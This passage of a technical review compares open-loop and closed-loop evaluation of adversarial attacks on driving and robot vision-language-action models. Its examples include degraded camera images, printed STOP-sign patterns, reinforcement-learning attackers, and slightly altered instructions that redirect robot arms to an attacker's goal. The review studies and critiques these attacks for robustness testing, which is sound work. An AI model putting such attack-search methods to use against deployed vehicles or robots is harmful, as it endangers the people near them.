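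If the garbling continues to the end of the run, even a long window can't separate new errors from old ones that persist. In the example above, a car with α = 1 is 0.2 metres off after ten steps, and a car with α = 0.9 is 0.2 metres off after 50. If the text then becomes clean, the first car stays 0.2 metres off, while the second is 0.07 metres off ten steps later. Ending the garbling partway through and continuing the rollout would show whether the policy absorbs the error.

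## The same perturbations scored both ways

A few studies have applied the same corruptions to recorded scenes and to a car that reacts to them. Some corruptions look almost harmless on recordings but cause collisions in a simulator. Others make a detector miss a sign in most frames, yet the car still stops for it. In most of these studies, however, the two tests also differed in ways other than feedback.

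### Degraded images and Impromptu-VLA

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, degraded the visual input of Impromptu-VLA, a 3-billion-parameter driving model. The model receives one front camera image and a text prompt that describes the vehicle's state and its last three seconds of motion.

The open-loop test used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and measured the path error one, two and three seconds ahead. The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous situations such as a stationary car in the vehicle's path. He and colleagues ran each scenario 30 times and reported a safety score, where higher is safer. They corrupted the input at every step without looking at the model's outputs, so neither test involved a search.

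| Change to the visual input | Path error | Safety score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Image replaced with random noise | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% |
| Image removed | 0.333 m (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% |
| Downsampled by 50% | 0.316 m (+1.6%) | 1.473 (−5.3%) | 78.0% |
| Downsampled by 75% | 0.318 m (+2.3%) | 1.132 (−27.2%) | 83.9% |
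| Downsampled by 90% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0% |
| Shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% |

Downsampling by 90%, which destroys fine detail by shrinking the image and enlarging it again, added 8 millimetres to the path error but cut the safety score by nearly a third. Even removing the image added only 22 millimetres to the path error, probably because on nuScenes a car's recent motion is enough to predict most of its path over the next three seconds. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small network given only the vehicle's own state matched camera-based planners on this dataset. Those planners also barely got worse when researchers blanked their cameras.

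One NeuroNCAP scenario shows how a low path error can hide a dangerous failure. A stationary car stands on the path that the human driver took in the original recording. Impromptu-VLA slows down when it is given the image, but continues close to the recorded path when it isn't. That behavior would give a low path error on the original recording, where the road was clear.

This failure doesn't depend on small errors building up through feedback. An open-loop test might have exposed it by checking whether the planned path runs into the obstacle in a single frame that shows it. The two tests differed in their scenes and their measures of harm, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

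Path error on nuScenes is not always this insensitive. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), strong image noise raised the path error of the planner UniAD from 0.94 to 1.38 metres.

The closed-loop percentages also look large partly because Impromptu-VLA avoided a collision in only 23.4% of clean runs. Downsampling by 90% reduced this to 15.0%, a relative drop of more than a third. For a model that avoids collisions 95% of the time, losing the same 8.4 percentage points would be a relative drop of about 9%.

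A weak baseline also makes it easier for a corruption to help. He and colleagues suggest that shuffling the visual input in large blocks improved the score by making the model more cautious. Alternatively, almost any disturbance may be able to interrupt a policy's usual way of failing. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a robot policy that picked up a drinks can in 10% of clean attempts. Two attacks on its images raised that rate by 28 and 33 percentage points.

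Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because one method of discarding image data inside the model cut the safety score by 17.4% when it removed half the data but by only 5.0% when it removed three quarters. The downsampling result is more convincing because the damage grew at each step and was large at both of the stronger settings. The 14.6% drop from removing the image is less certain. All of these results come from one model.

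### STOP signs that detectors missed

An older study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite disagreement. Security researchers had designed several printed patterns that keep an object detector from recognising a STOP sign, and had judged them by how often the detector missed the sign in individual frames. The study tested whether these misses would make a car run the sign.

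Researchers filmed printed signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and ran four detectors on the footage. Four of the five combinations of attack and detector had miss rates between 41% and 71%, and the fifth had a miss rate of 5.2%. In a simulator, none of the five caused the car to cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The miss rates make the attacks look more effective than they were, because each is an average over nine distance ranges, including distant ones where the detectors often miss an ordinary sign. By the same average, the detector YOLO v2 missed 66% of unaltered signs and 71% of signs under attack. The corresponding rates were 44% and 53% for one attack on YOLO v3, and 26% and 41% for YOLO v5.

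The distances at which the attacks worked mattered even more. The table shows how often YOLO v3 detected the sign without an attack, under an existing attack, and under Wang and colleagues' redesign of that attack.

| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign | Existing attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 87.3% | 6.0% |
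| 20–25 m | 80.1% | 42.9% | 0.6% |
| 25–30 m | 11.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under the existing attack, the detector still finds the sign in 87.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and a tracker keeps following the sign through the frames the detector misses. With settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, the tracker starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 12.7% produces six in a row about four times in a million. The tracker is therefore following the sign before the car has to brake.

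The redesigned attack targeted the distances at which the car must detect the sign in order to stop. Under this attack, YOLO v3 detected the sign in only 6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so four detections in a row were very unlikely. The car failed to stop in every run at 30 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour, where it can stop in about 10 metres, it failed to stop in 40% of runs.

Across six combinations of detector and speed, the redesigned attacks raised the violation rate from zero to about 70% on average. This average excludes combinations where the car also ran an ordinary sign. The overall miss rates rose much less and didn't predict violations. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a miss rate of 62.3% and caused violations in 80% of runs at 30 miles per hour and in all runs at 35. The existing attack on YOLO v2 had a higher miss rate, 71.2%, but caused no violations.

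The software simulated the attacks by randomly deleting the simulator's correct detections, with a probability equal to the filmed miss rate at each distance. The printed patterns never appeared in the simulated images. Braking could change how long the car spent in each distance range, but viewing angle and motion blur had no effect on detection.

Random deletion may also have made the existing attacks look weaker than they were. Consecutive camera frames look alike, so real misses tend to come in runs, and a tracker drops an object after a run of misses. If two cars both detected the sign in 87% of frames, the one whose misses were consecutive would be more likely to lose track of it.

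The absence of violations also depended on the car braking hard. When it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6.0, the existing attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Attacks that hid pedestrians from the detector were more harmful. Existing versions caused collisions in about 47% of runs on average.

The misleading result in the STOP-sign tests came largely from testing the detector alone. Feedback was probably not the main reason the two tests disagreed. Running the detector and tracker together on the recorded video would have shown, without a simulator, that the system was still tracking the sign.

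### One street, recorded and driven

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of feedback by testing the same steering model on the same street in both open loop and closed loop. They first corrupted the images in a 128-second recording and compared the model's steering commands on the corrupted and clean images. They then injected the same corruptions into the live camera feed of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove part of that street at 20 kilometres per hour. They started with the strongest version of each corruption and weakened it until the car completed the route.

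The largest errors on the recording predicted failure. Six corruptions that were fast enough to run on the car had an average squared steering error above 1, and all six made the car fail at the three highest of five strengths. Among corruptions with smaller errors, the size of the error predicted failure much less reliably. Simulated raindrops had an error of 0.80, but the car completed the route with the raindrops at full strength. A blur that imitates frosted glass had an error of only 0.23, yet the car oversteered and failed at the three highest strengths. A filter that keeps mainly edges and fine detail had an error of 0.10, and with the filter at full strength the car collided 96% of the way along the route.

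Lambertenghi and colleagues found similar mismatches in a second driving system, which detects obstacles with lidar (laser range sensors). Randomly deleting lidar points removed about 26% of the detections on the recording, but the car still completed the route. One type of random noise removed less than 4% of the detections but made the car fail at every strength. During the drives, detected vehicles sometimes vanished for a few frames and then reappeared. This seems to have disrupted the planner, and an average detection rate doesn't show when such misses happen.

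The study included 119 real-car drives, spread over dozens of corruptions at up to five strengths. Few of these conditions could be repeated, so some individual mismatches could be due to chance.

### Ranking attack methods

Open-loop tests might still identify the most harmful attack, even if they can't predict how much harm it does. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method, CAD, with ten existing ways of adding noise to camera images. None of the methods had access to the attacked model's parameters. In the open-loop tests, two models, Dolphins and DriveLM, answered questions about recorded traffic scenes. In the closed-loop test, a third model, LMDrive, drove in the CARLA simulator. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

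| Attack | Dolphins (open loop) | DriveLM (open loop) | LMDrive (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.88 | 53.55 | 49.29 |
| CAD | 34.67 | 46.32 | 39.99 |
| AnyAttack | 38.42 | 48.62 | 46.91 |
| SGA | 43.26 | 49.52 | 42.92 |

CAD was strongest in all three tests. Among the ten existing methods, AnyAttack ranked first in both open-loop tests but sixth in the simulator. SGA ranked eighth and ninth in the open-loop tests but first in the simulator.

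The victim model and the task also changed, so feedback isn't the only possible explanation for the different rankings. The simulator ranking of the ten existing methods has a rank correlation of −0.35 with the Dolphins ranking and −0.15 with the DriveLM ranking. But the two open-loop rankings correlate at only 0.35 with each other, so the order changes considerably even without feedback. With ten methods, all three correlations could be due to chance. Each simulator score is also an average of only three runs, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the changed order to the instability of the simulation.

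In an earlier study, *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked the same three models with access to their parameters. FGSM, a simple one-step attack, hardly affected the open-loop scores, lowering DriveLM's from 56.55 to 56.01 and slightly raising Dolphins'. In the simulator, it more than doubled LMDrive's rate of collisions with fixed objects, from 1.99 to 4.49. The two strongest attacks ranked the same in all three tests, however, so large differences between attacks can carry over from open-loop to closed-loop evaluation.

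### Ranking unperturbed models

More evidence exists on whether open-loop scores can rank driving models that are not under attack. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published results on recorded scenes with driving scores on Bench2Drive. Lower displacement error should go with better driving, so a perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1. The paper reports a weak correlation of −0.36 across seven methods, but the figures in its own table give −0.14. Seven methods are too few for either value to show that displacement error is useless as a predictor, since the 95% interval around −0.36 runs from roughly −0.88 to 0.54.

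NAVSIM's safety-aware score, which had the much stronger correlation of 0.90, is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a serious failure on either can reduce the total to zero. TTC measures the time to a possible collision, EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort.

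Progress was the best single predictor of the closed-loop score, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation for collision avoidance was only 0.45, partly because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. NAVSIM's main ranking error was placing SafeDrive third overall, when it came fifth in Bench2Drive. SafeDrive had the best collision score, but Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly, so extreme caution lowers the score more there.

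The two correlations come from different sets of methods and different scoring rules, so the gap between −0.36 and 0.90 isn't entirely due to the metrics. Only three methods appear in both sets. Displacement error ranks them in the reverse of their closed-loop order and NAVSIM's score ranks them correctly, but three methods are very little evidence.

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in open loop and closed loop on the same recreated intersections, which avoided the problem of comparing results from different scenes. VAD had a lower path error than UniAD (0.89 metres against 1.08) but completed fewer drives successfully (35% against 47%). A much larger difference in path error did match a difference in driving success. AD-MLP, which uses only the vehicle's past motion and can't see the road, had a path error of 8.36 metres and the lowest success rate, 1%. On nuScenes,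 path error had not revealed this weakness.

A metric can rank models correctly on clean inputs and still fail to rank attacks. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 on recorded scenes and 50, 60 and 70 in a simulator. Blur and glare each lower every model's recorded score by one point. In the simulator, blur lowers each model's score by two points and glare lowers it by 30. The recorded scores still rank the three models correctly under either corruption, but they don't show that glare is far more dangerous than blur. NAVSIM's correlation of 0.90 describes differences between models, but evaluating attacks requires comparing different inputs to the same model.

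Searching for damaging inputs can further weaken the relationship between open-loop and closed-loop scores, because the search selects the inputs that change the open-loop score most, even if they have little effect on driving. The existing STOP-sign attacks gave equal weight to all sizes of the sign in the image, and the resulting patterns worked best at distances where missing the sign made no difference to driving.

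The relevant correlation is therefore across many perturbations of a single model. He et al. tested fifteen on Impromptu-VLA, including several ways of discarding or shuffling image data that the table above leaves out. If path error identified the most harmful ones, it would have a strong negative rank correlation with the safety score. The correlation is +0.38, which is in the wrong direction but could be due to chance. Removing the image produced the largest path error, but downsampling it by 90% reduced the safety score by more than twice as much.

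## Searching over whole rollouts

Rollout-level search compares how whole runs end under different corruptions. It combines the search of the usual open-loop test with the feedback of the usual closed-loop test. Its theory comes from reinforcement learning and predates VLA models.

### The attacker's decision problem

A Markov decision process is a standard model of choices made in sequence. At each step, a decision-maker sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action.

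Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, showed that attacking a fixed policy is a problem of this kind. The attacker makes the decisions, and the policy becomes part of the attacker's surroundings:

- **State:** the true situation *s*, such as the positions of the car and the traffic.
- **Action:** the perturbed input *ŝ*, which the attacker picks from a permitted set *B*(*s*).
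- **Transition:** the policy reacts to *ŝ*, but the world moves on from the true state *s* to a new state *s′*.
- **Reward:** the loss *c* that the policy suffers at that step.

Let *H*(*s*) be the most harm the attacker can expect to cause from state *s* onward. Then

*H*(*s*) = max over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of E[ *c* + γ·*H*(*s′*) ]

where E averages over chance in the policy and the world, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later harm counts. If γ is 0, the attacker cares only about the current step, which makes the attack greedy. For a problem with a finite number of states, repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges to the exact worst case.

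The equation assumes that the policy stays fixed and reacts only to its current input. Alpamayo takes several past frames, so the state would have to include those frames. That makes far too many states to solve the equation exactly, so an attacker has to search or learn from rollouts instead.

An attacker who can set the text only once, before the drive begins, has the simpler problem of finding the single text with the highest expected loss over the rollout. If the attacker can change the text at every step, the worst-case expected loss is at least as high, since the attacker could always repeat the same text.

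Zhang and colleagues also prove a link between errors at single steps and harm over a whole run. Let *D* be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The total reward lost to the best possible attack is at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · *R* · *D*

where *R* is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. In principle, then, tests on single observations could rule out serious harm over a rollout. In practice the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, it improves on the obvious limit (the gap between the best and worst possible totals) only if *D* is below about 1%. *D* also covers every state, including those far from any recording, and every permitted perturbation, including those a search never tries.

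### A two-step example

Suppose a car on a two-lane road is two steps away from meeting an oncoming lorry, and an attacker can corrupt the car's input at both steps. At the first step, the attacker can make the car either brake hard or drift slightly left. The damage figures are invented.

| First corruption | Damage at step 1 | Most damage possible at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes hard | 3 | 1 | 4 |
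| Car drifts left | 1 | 10 | 11 |

A greedy attacker chooses braking, because 3 is more than 1. But the car is then slow and still in its lane, so the second corruption can do little. The drift leaves the car close to the centre line, where a second corruption that delays its correction lets the lorry hit it. An attacker who plans ahead compares 3 + γ for braking with 1 + 10γ for the drift, and chooses the drift whenever γ is above 2/9.

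Which attack does more damage also depends on what happens after the first step. If the input at step 2 is clean and the policy steers back into its lane, the drift does only 1 unit of damage, and braking does more. A test on the recorded frame would rank braking first in both cases.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer example on a small grid with a goal and several traps. The attacker can make the agent believe it is one square away from its true position. The agent easily reaches the goal without interference, but the best attack makes it walk into a trap repeatedly. Its policy was an exact table, so the failure didn't come from a neural network misreading its input.

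### Greedy and planned attacks compared

For larger problems, the 2021 study used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that added small errors to a robot's sensor readings at every step. The attacker's reward was the negative of the robot's reward, and it needed no access to the policy's parameters. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) later introduced a stronger attack that uses those parameters. Both studies attacked the same kind of policy on four simulated walking and running robots, with the same limits on error size. The table gives the robot's average reward, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

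| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Greedy: largest change in action | Greedy: lowest estimated future reward | Learned attack, Zhang and colleagues | Learned attack, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

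The attack that changes the action most is the closest counterpart to choosing a prompt by how far it moves a planned path. It did more damage than random noise on every robot but less than any attack that accounted for later reward. The attack in the next column also treats each step separately, but it pushes the robot toward the action with the lowest estimated future reward. That reward is normally estimated as if the policy will act undisturbed afterwards, so the attack misses sequences like the drift followed by a delayed correction.

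On Ant and HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest greedy attack made the robot stop, while their learned attack made it travel backwards. They report the lowest reward across several settings for each attack, which somewhat favours both attacks in comparisons with random noise.

Planning ahead helps only if the attacker can learn to do it. Sun and colleagues also ran the 2021 method on Atari video games, where the attacker has to choose a change to every pixel of the screen. A greedy attack did more damage than the 2021 method in all 13 combinations of game and agent. In Pong, the agent scored 21 without an attack, 20 under the 2021 method and −10 under the greedy attack. In Sun and colleagues' own method, a learned component decides which action to push the agent toward, and a separate optimiser finds an image change that does so. The games have few actions and many pixels,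 so the learned component has much less to learn. This attack had the strongest effect in all 13 cases and reduced the Pong score to −21, the lowest possible.

### One altered instruction and a different task

In June 2026, Puthumanaillam and colleagues applied rollout-level search to VLA models that control robot arms. Their attacker changes a few characters of the instruction before the episode begins and can't intervene again. The robot rereads the altered instruction each time it plans.

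An attack succeeds only if the robot achieves the attacker's goal and fails the original task, so deviating from the usual path isn't enough. For example, if the instruction is to put a bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on a plate, the bowl must end up on the plate. The altered text must still read as the original command and can't mention the attacker's goal or contain a correction. Automatic checks enforce these rules, including one that uses a language model to judge whether the task is still the same.

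The simulated tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. A pair of an episode and an attacker's goal counted as "attackable" only if the robot completed the original task on the clean instruction and reached the attacker's goal when told to directly. The redirection rates in the table cover only these pairs. The last column shows each rate multiplied by the share of pairs in which the direct instruction worked, which is an upper limit on the share of all pairs that were redirected.

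| Model | Original task, clean instruction | Attacker's goal, direct instruction | Redirected, attackable pairs | Redirected, all pairs (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 89% |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 90% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 79% |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 81% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 89% |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 77% |
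| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 64% |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 63% |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 76% |

The exclusions are reasonable, because a robot that already fails on the clean instruction would make the attack look stronger than it is. But they limit the claim to switching the robot between two tasks it can already do, so the rates don't cover goals beyond its abilities. The excluded pairs are not safe either, since an attacker who only wanted the robot to fail might succeed on them easily.

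Chance is a smaller problem here than in the driving tests, because a robot told to use the stove rarely puts the bowl on a plate by accident, whereas a car can end up half a metre off course for many reasons. However, four of the nine models (π0.5, Octo, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1) choose actions partly at random, and the study judged each on one rollout with a fixed random seed, so some of the successful instructions might fail with another seed. The choice of seed can't explain the overall result, because the five models without this randomness had redirection rates of 82.8% to 95.6%.

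The hardware test repeats each condition more often. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tabletop tasks for a small physical arm, the SO-100. They ran the search on the arm itself, with a person resetting the objects between attempts. They then tested each final instruction in 15 trials, shifting objects by up to about 3 centimetres and turning them by up to about 15 degrees. People judged the outcomes from camera recordings without seeing the search history. Success on the original task fell sharply under the altered instructions, so the weakness isn't just due to the simulator or one starting position.

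### What recorded observations miss

Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that a search on recorded observations scores instructions in the wrong states. The recordings show what the robot sees when it follows the clean instruction. An altered instruction may change the first reach slightly, so that the next image shows the gripper at another angle or an object partly hidden behind it. The attack's success depends on how the policy responds to those images, which the recordings don't contain.

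Their method alternates between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. It scores many candidate instructions on saved observations, which takes little compute, and runs only the most promising ones in full. It then adds the observations from those runs to the saved set, so the next round of scoring covers states that altered instructions produce. DAgger improves a policy's training data in much the same way.

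An appendix compares versions of the search for π0.5 on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Search method | Redirected |
|---|---|
| Random valid changes | 11.7% |
| Search on fixed observations | 54.8% |
| Full scoring, without adding new observations | 79.3% |
| Full method | 95.1% |

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that feedback improves a search, but the size of the gain is unclear. The appendix lists the same components for the two middle methods, although their success rates differ by 24.5 percentage points. Learning from new rollouts adds 16 or 40 points, depending on which of the two is the proper baseline. Searches using fixed observations still found a redirecting instruction in more than half of the cases, so fixed observations are still useful as a guide.

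The random row doesn't fill the bottom-right cell of the earlier table either. Its successes took 1,846 model queries on average, far more than one rollout needs, so each episode probably allowed many random tries.

The appendix also reports that the full method needed only 41.6 queries per success, which is hard to reconcile with its own rule that the clean run and the run with the direct instruction count toward the total. π0.5 plans once every five actions, and an ordinary run on these tasks takes about 105 actions according to *SABER*, a separate study of the same benchmark. The two preliminary runs would therefore use about 42 queries before the search scored any candidates. The success rates may well be sound, but the query counts are poor evidence that feedback reduces the number of queries a search needs.

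Another experiment tested how the altered text affects the robot during a run. At each planning step of a redirected rollout, the researchers also computed the model's actions under the clean instruction and under the attacker's direct instruction. For most of the run, the actions under the altered text were closer to those under the attacker's instruction, especially where the two tasks called for different movements. The altered text therefore steers the robot steadily toward the new destination, rather than causing one early mistake that feedback magnifies.

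### Learning an attacker from rollout rewards

The redirection study runs a new search for every episode. In *SABER* (March 2026), Wu, Shi and colleagues instead trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to alter instructions for many tasks. After each attempt, they ran the robot in simulation and compared the run with one using the original instruction. They trained separate attackers to cause task failures, longer runs, and violations such as collisions or excessive force.

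The attackers trained against π0.5 on 28 LIBERO tasks, then faced six models on 12 other tasks. Five of those models were not used in training. Average task success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. The attacker trained to lengthen runs increased the number of actions by 55%, and the one trained to cause violations increased violations by 33%. Success fell from 100% to 51.1% on tasks that mainly test whether the robot understands the goal, but only from 95.6% to 86.7% on tasks that test spatial relations.

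These figures are lower than redirection rates above 90%, but they come from very different tests. SABER's attacker does no new search on the test episode and has not seen the task before. Its text rules are also looser, allowing up to 200 character edits and the addition of whole clauses. The instructions for longer runs changed by 122 characters on average. If an added clause asks for extra care, a robot that takes longer may just be following the instruction.

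SABER provides little evidence on how much rollout rewards strengthen an attack. Its closest comparison is with GPT-5 mini, a larger language model that had the same editing tools but wasn't trained on rollouts. GPT-5 mini lowered π0.5's success rate by 14.5 percentage points and the trained attacker lowered it by 16.7, a difference of about one episode out of the 60 tested. However, the trained attacker made less than half as many character edits. Wu and colleagues didn't test an attacker trained to change only the robot's next action, which would have isolated the value of seeing the whole run.

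Training the attacker on rollout rewards alone also worked poorly. When Wu and colleagues left out the initial training on example edits, the attacker lowered success by only 8.7 points. A single reward at the end of a run gives an untrained attacker little information about which edit helped.

### A "rollout" inside the policy

*Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack on π0.5, which uses greedy search in a closed loop rather than searching over whole rollouts. π0.5 produces an action by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several small steps. The paper calls these internal steps a rollout. The attack changes the camera image to disturb every refinement step as well as the final action. It repeats the optimisation each time the robot replans, with full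 access to the model's parameters, but does not account for later images.

The table shows how far success fell on the main task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pixel limit is the largest permitted change to any colour value, out of 255.

| Pixel limit | Disturbing all refinement steps | Disturbing only the final action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The extra targets seem to help when the permitted change is tiny, probably because they give the optimiser more information about how the image affects the action. The evidence that they help on task success is thin, since it comes from eight random seeds at the smallest limit. On two further tasks, neither version reduced task success by more than 0.05 at that limit.

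A control better separates the effect of search from that of feedback. Random noise at the largest limit caused no drop, while greedy searches on the same task and in the same loop caused a drop of 0.98. Feedback was present in both cases, so the search made the difference. The greedy result also shows that looking ahead isn't always necessary, because planning can't add much to the failure rate when a greedy attack already makes nearly every run fail. Planning can help more when the permitted changes are small or when the attacker wants a particular outcome, such as the bowl on the plate.

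### What a rollout search can still get wrong

A rollout search takes a lot of compute. The redirection study's default settings allow up to eight rounds of 16 rollouts per episode. On 50 driving clips, the same settings would require up to 6,400 rollouts, compared with 50 for a test with random corruption. None of these studies searched over whole rollouts of a driving model.

The search can also exploit faults in the simulator. In AlpaSim tests where the other cars keep to their recorded paths, a search for collisions might favour text that makes the car brake, because the recorded car behind would hit it without slowing down. Random corruption can cause the same false collision, but a search selects for it. Evaluators should therefore include traffic that reacts and slightly different starting positions when they rerun winning perturbations.

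Even a search that uses a lot of compute may miss the worst case. On the simulated robot Ant, two policies trained to resist attacks kept average rewards of 2,511 and 3,765 under the learned attack of Zhang and colleagues, then the strongest available. Sun and colleagues used a better search to attack the same policies in the same simulator, with errors of the same size, and the rewards fell to −1,296 and 220.

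## Realism and computing cost

Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not search at each step of the simulation because they thought doing so "would be unrealistic" with a model called so often. The timing supports their view if the attacker has to search while the car is driving.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that one call to Alpamayo 1 takes 99 milliseconds on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell processor. That just meets the typical requirement of 100 milliseconds, so the model can plan about ten times a second, with no time for a search within a control interval. A search of 100 sequential calls would take 9.9 seconds, or 99 control intervals, and a car at 36 kilometres per hour would travel 99 metres in that time. The successful searches against Alpamayo 1's path needed only 18.6 queries on average, but even those would take 1.8 seconds. *FlashDrive* reports 704 milliseconds for an unoptimised call to Alpamayo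 1, and 100 of those would take 70 seconds.

An attacker with 100 copies of the model could run all the queries at once. The copies would need the car's live camera images, and their answers would arrive one interval late, when the car had moved about a metre. The success condition for recorded scenes depends on where the human driver went next, which is not yet known on a live road, so the attacker would also need a different condition, such as the distance from the model's plan for clean text.

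### Searching before the drive

None of this stops an attacker who searches in advance and replays the result. In the robot redirection study, for example, the attacker fixed the altered instruction before the robot moved. Alpamayo's default prompt would suit this approach because it is the same on every drive. At 99 milliseconds per call, one processor can try about 870,000 corruptions in a day, far more than the open-loop search on 195 scenes, which needed at most 19,500.

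This attacker doesn't know the future scenes, and a text that spoils the path on one recording may do nothing on another street. The 33.6% success rate against Alpamayo 1 doesn't measure the risk from a prepared attack, because the search could choose a different text for every scene. The roughly 66 successes could come from 66 texts that each work on only one scene. To test a prepared attack, an evaluator would search for a single text that spoils the path on many recordings, then replay it unchanged on scenes the search never used.

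### Misheard words and scrambled letters

A misheard command normally stays in the system until someone repeats it or gives another. In a 20-second clip with ten model calls per second, one early mistake could reach the policy 200 times. The closed-loop test instead introduces a new error at each model call. That would be realistic for a faulty connection that garbles the text differently each time, but it imitates a speech recogniser poorly and probably understates the harm.

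The errors themselves also look different. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, checked a speech recogniser's transcripts of thirteen young British men with regional accents, talking in a quiet room. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Of these, 59% were substitutions, 37% were missing words and 4% were extra words. About two thirds of the substitutions sounded at least somewhat like the original words, but 88.5% of all substitutions lost the original meaning. The recogniser turned "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that", and "Leicester" into "less time". It got "Leicester" right 8 times out of 13, so repeating a destination might correct the error or produce a new one.

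Teymoorianfard and colleagues allow only changes that preserve the meaning, which excludes most of these substitutions. The rule is reasonable because if a recogniser turns "left" into "right" and the car turns right, the policy has followed its instructions and the recogniser is at fault. An evaluator should count such cases separately from those in which a harmless change in wording disturbs the driving. But a test that leaves out recognition errors that change the meaning can't be used to estimate how dangerous a voice interface is.

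The text-repair defence that Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested may also work less well in a real car than it did in their tests. It can repair scrambled letters because they produce obvious misspellings. A misheard word is usually spelt correctly, so a spelling repair has little evidence of an error.

Experiments on text-only language models suggest that the type of error matters. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compared spoken and typed versions of questions in mathematics, science and programming. Six kinds of spoken-style rewording lowered accuracy by 9.7% on average, relative to the clean questions, and six kinds of typing error lowered it by 3.0%. Replacing words with others that sound the same lowered it by only 0.4%, although the experiment changed at most three words per question. Testing a driving policy with scrambled letters could therefore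 overstate or understate the effect of misheard words.

Little evidence comes from vehicles. Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions*, mixed 20 spoken sentences with noise recorded in three cars while idling, at 60 km/h and at 120 km/h. Word errors increased with noise, but the microphone's frequency response made no clear difference. They used the smallest version of the Whisper speech recogniser and measured how many words were wrong, but did not examine what the wrong words were.

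The mix of errors also depends on the recogniser, so one noise generator can't represent every car. Extra words were rare in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, but in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, they were Gemini's most common error on English speech in a quiet room.

*AISHELL-5* (2025) provides better material, with more than 100 hours of publicly available conversation recorded in cars. The recordings cover 60 combinations of speed, open windows, music and other conditions, and the collection includes a further 40 hours of cabin noise. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) describes an internal test set of spoken commands for controlling a car. None of these speech studies passed the faulty transcripts to a driving policy. *From Intent to Action* (2026), which tests whether language models authorise voice commands safely, assumes perfect transcription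 and leaves errors to future work.

An evaluator could close much of this gap by mixing spoken commands with cabin noise, transcribing them with the speech recogniser the car would use, and holding each transcript fixed until the next command. The simulation would need no more computation than it does with fresh noise.

### What one budget buys

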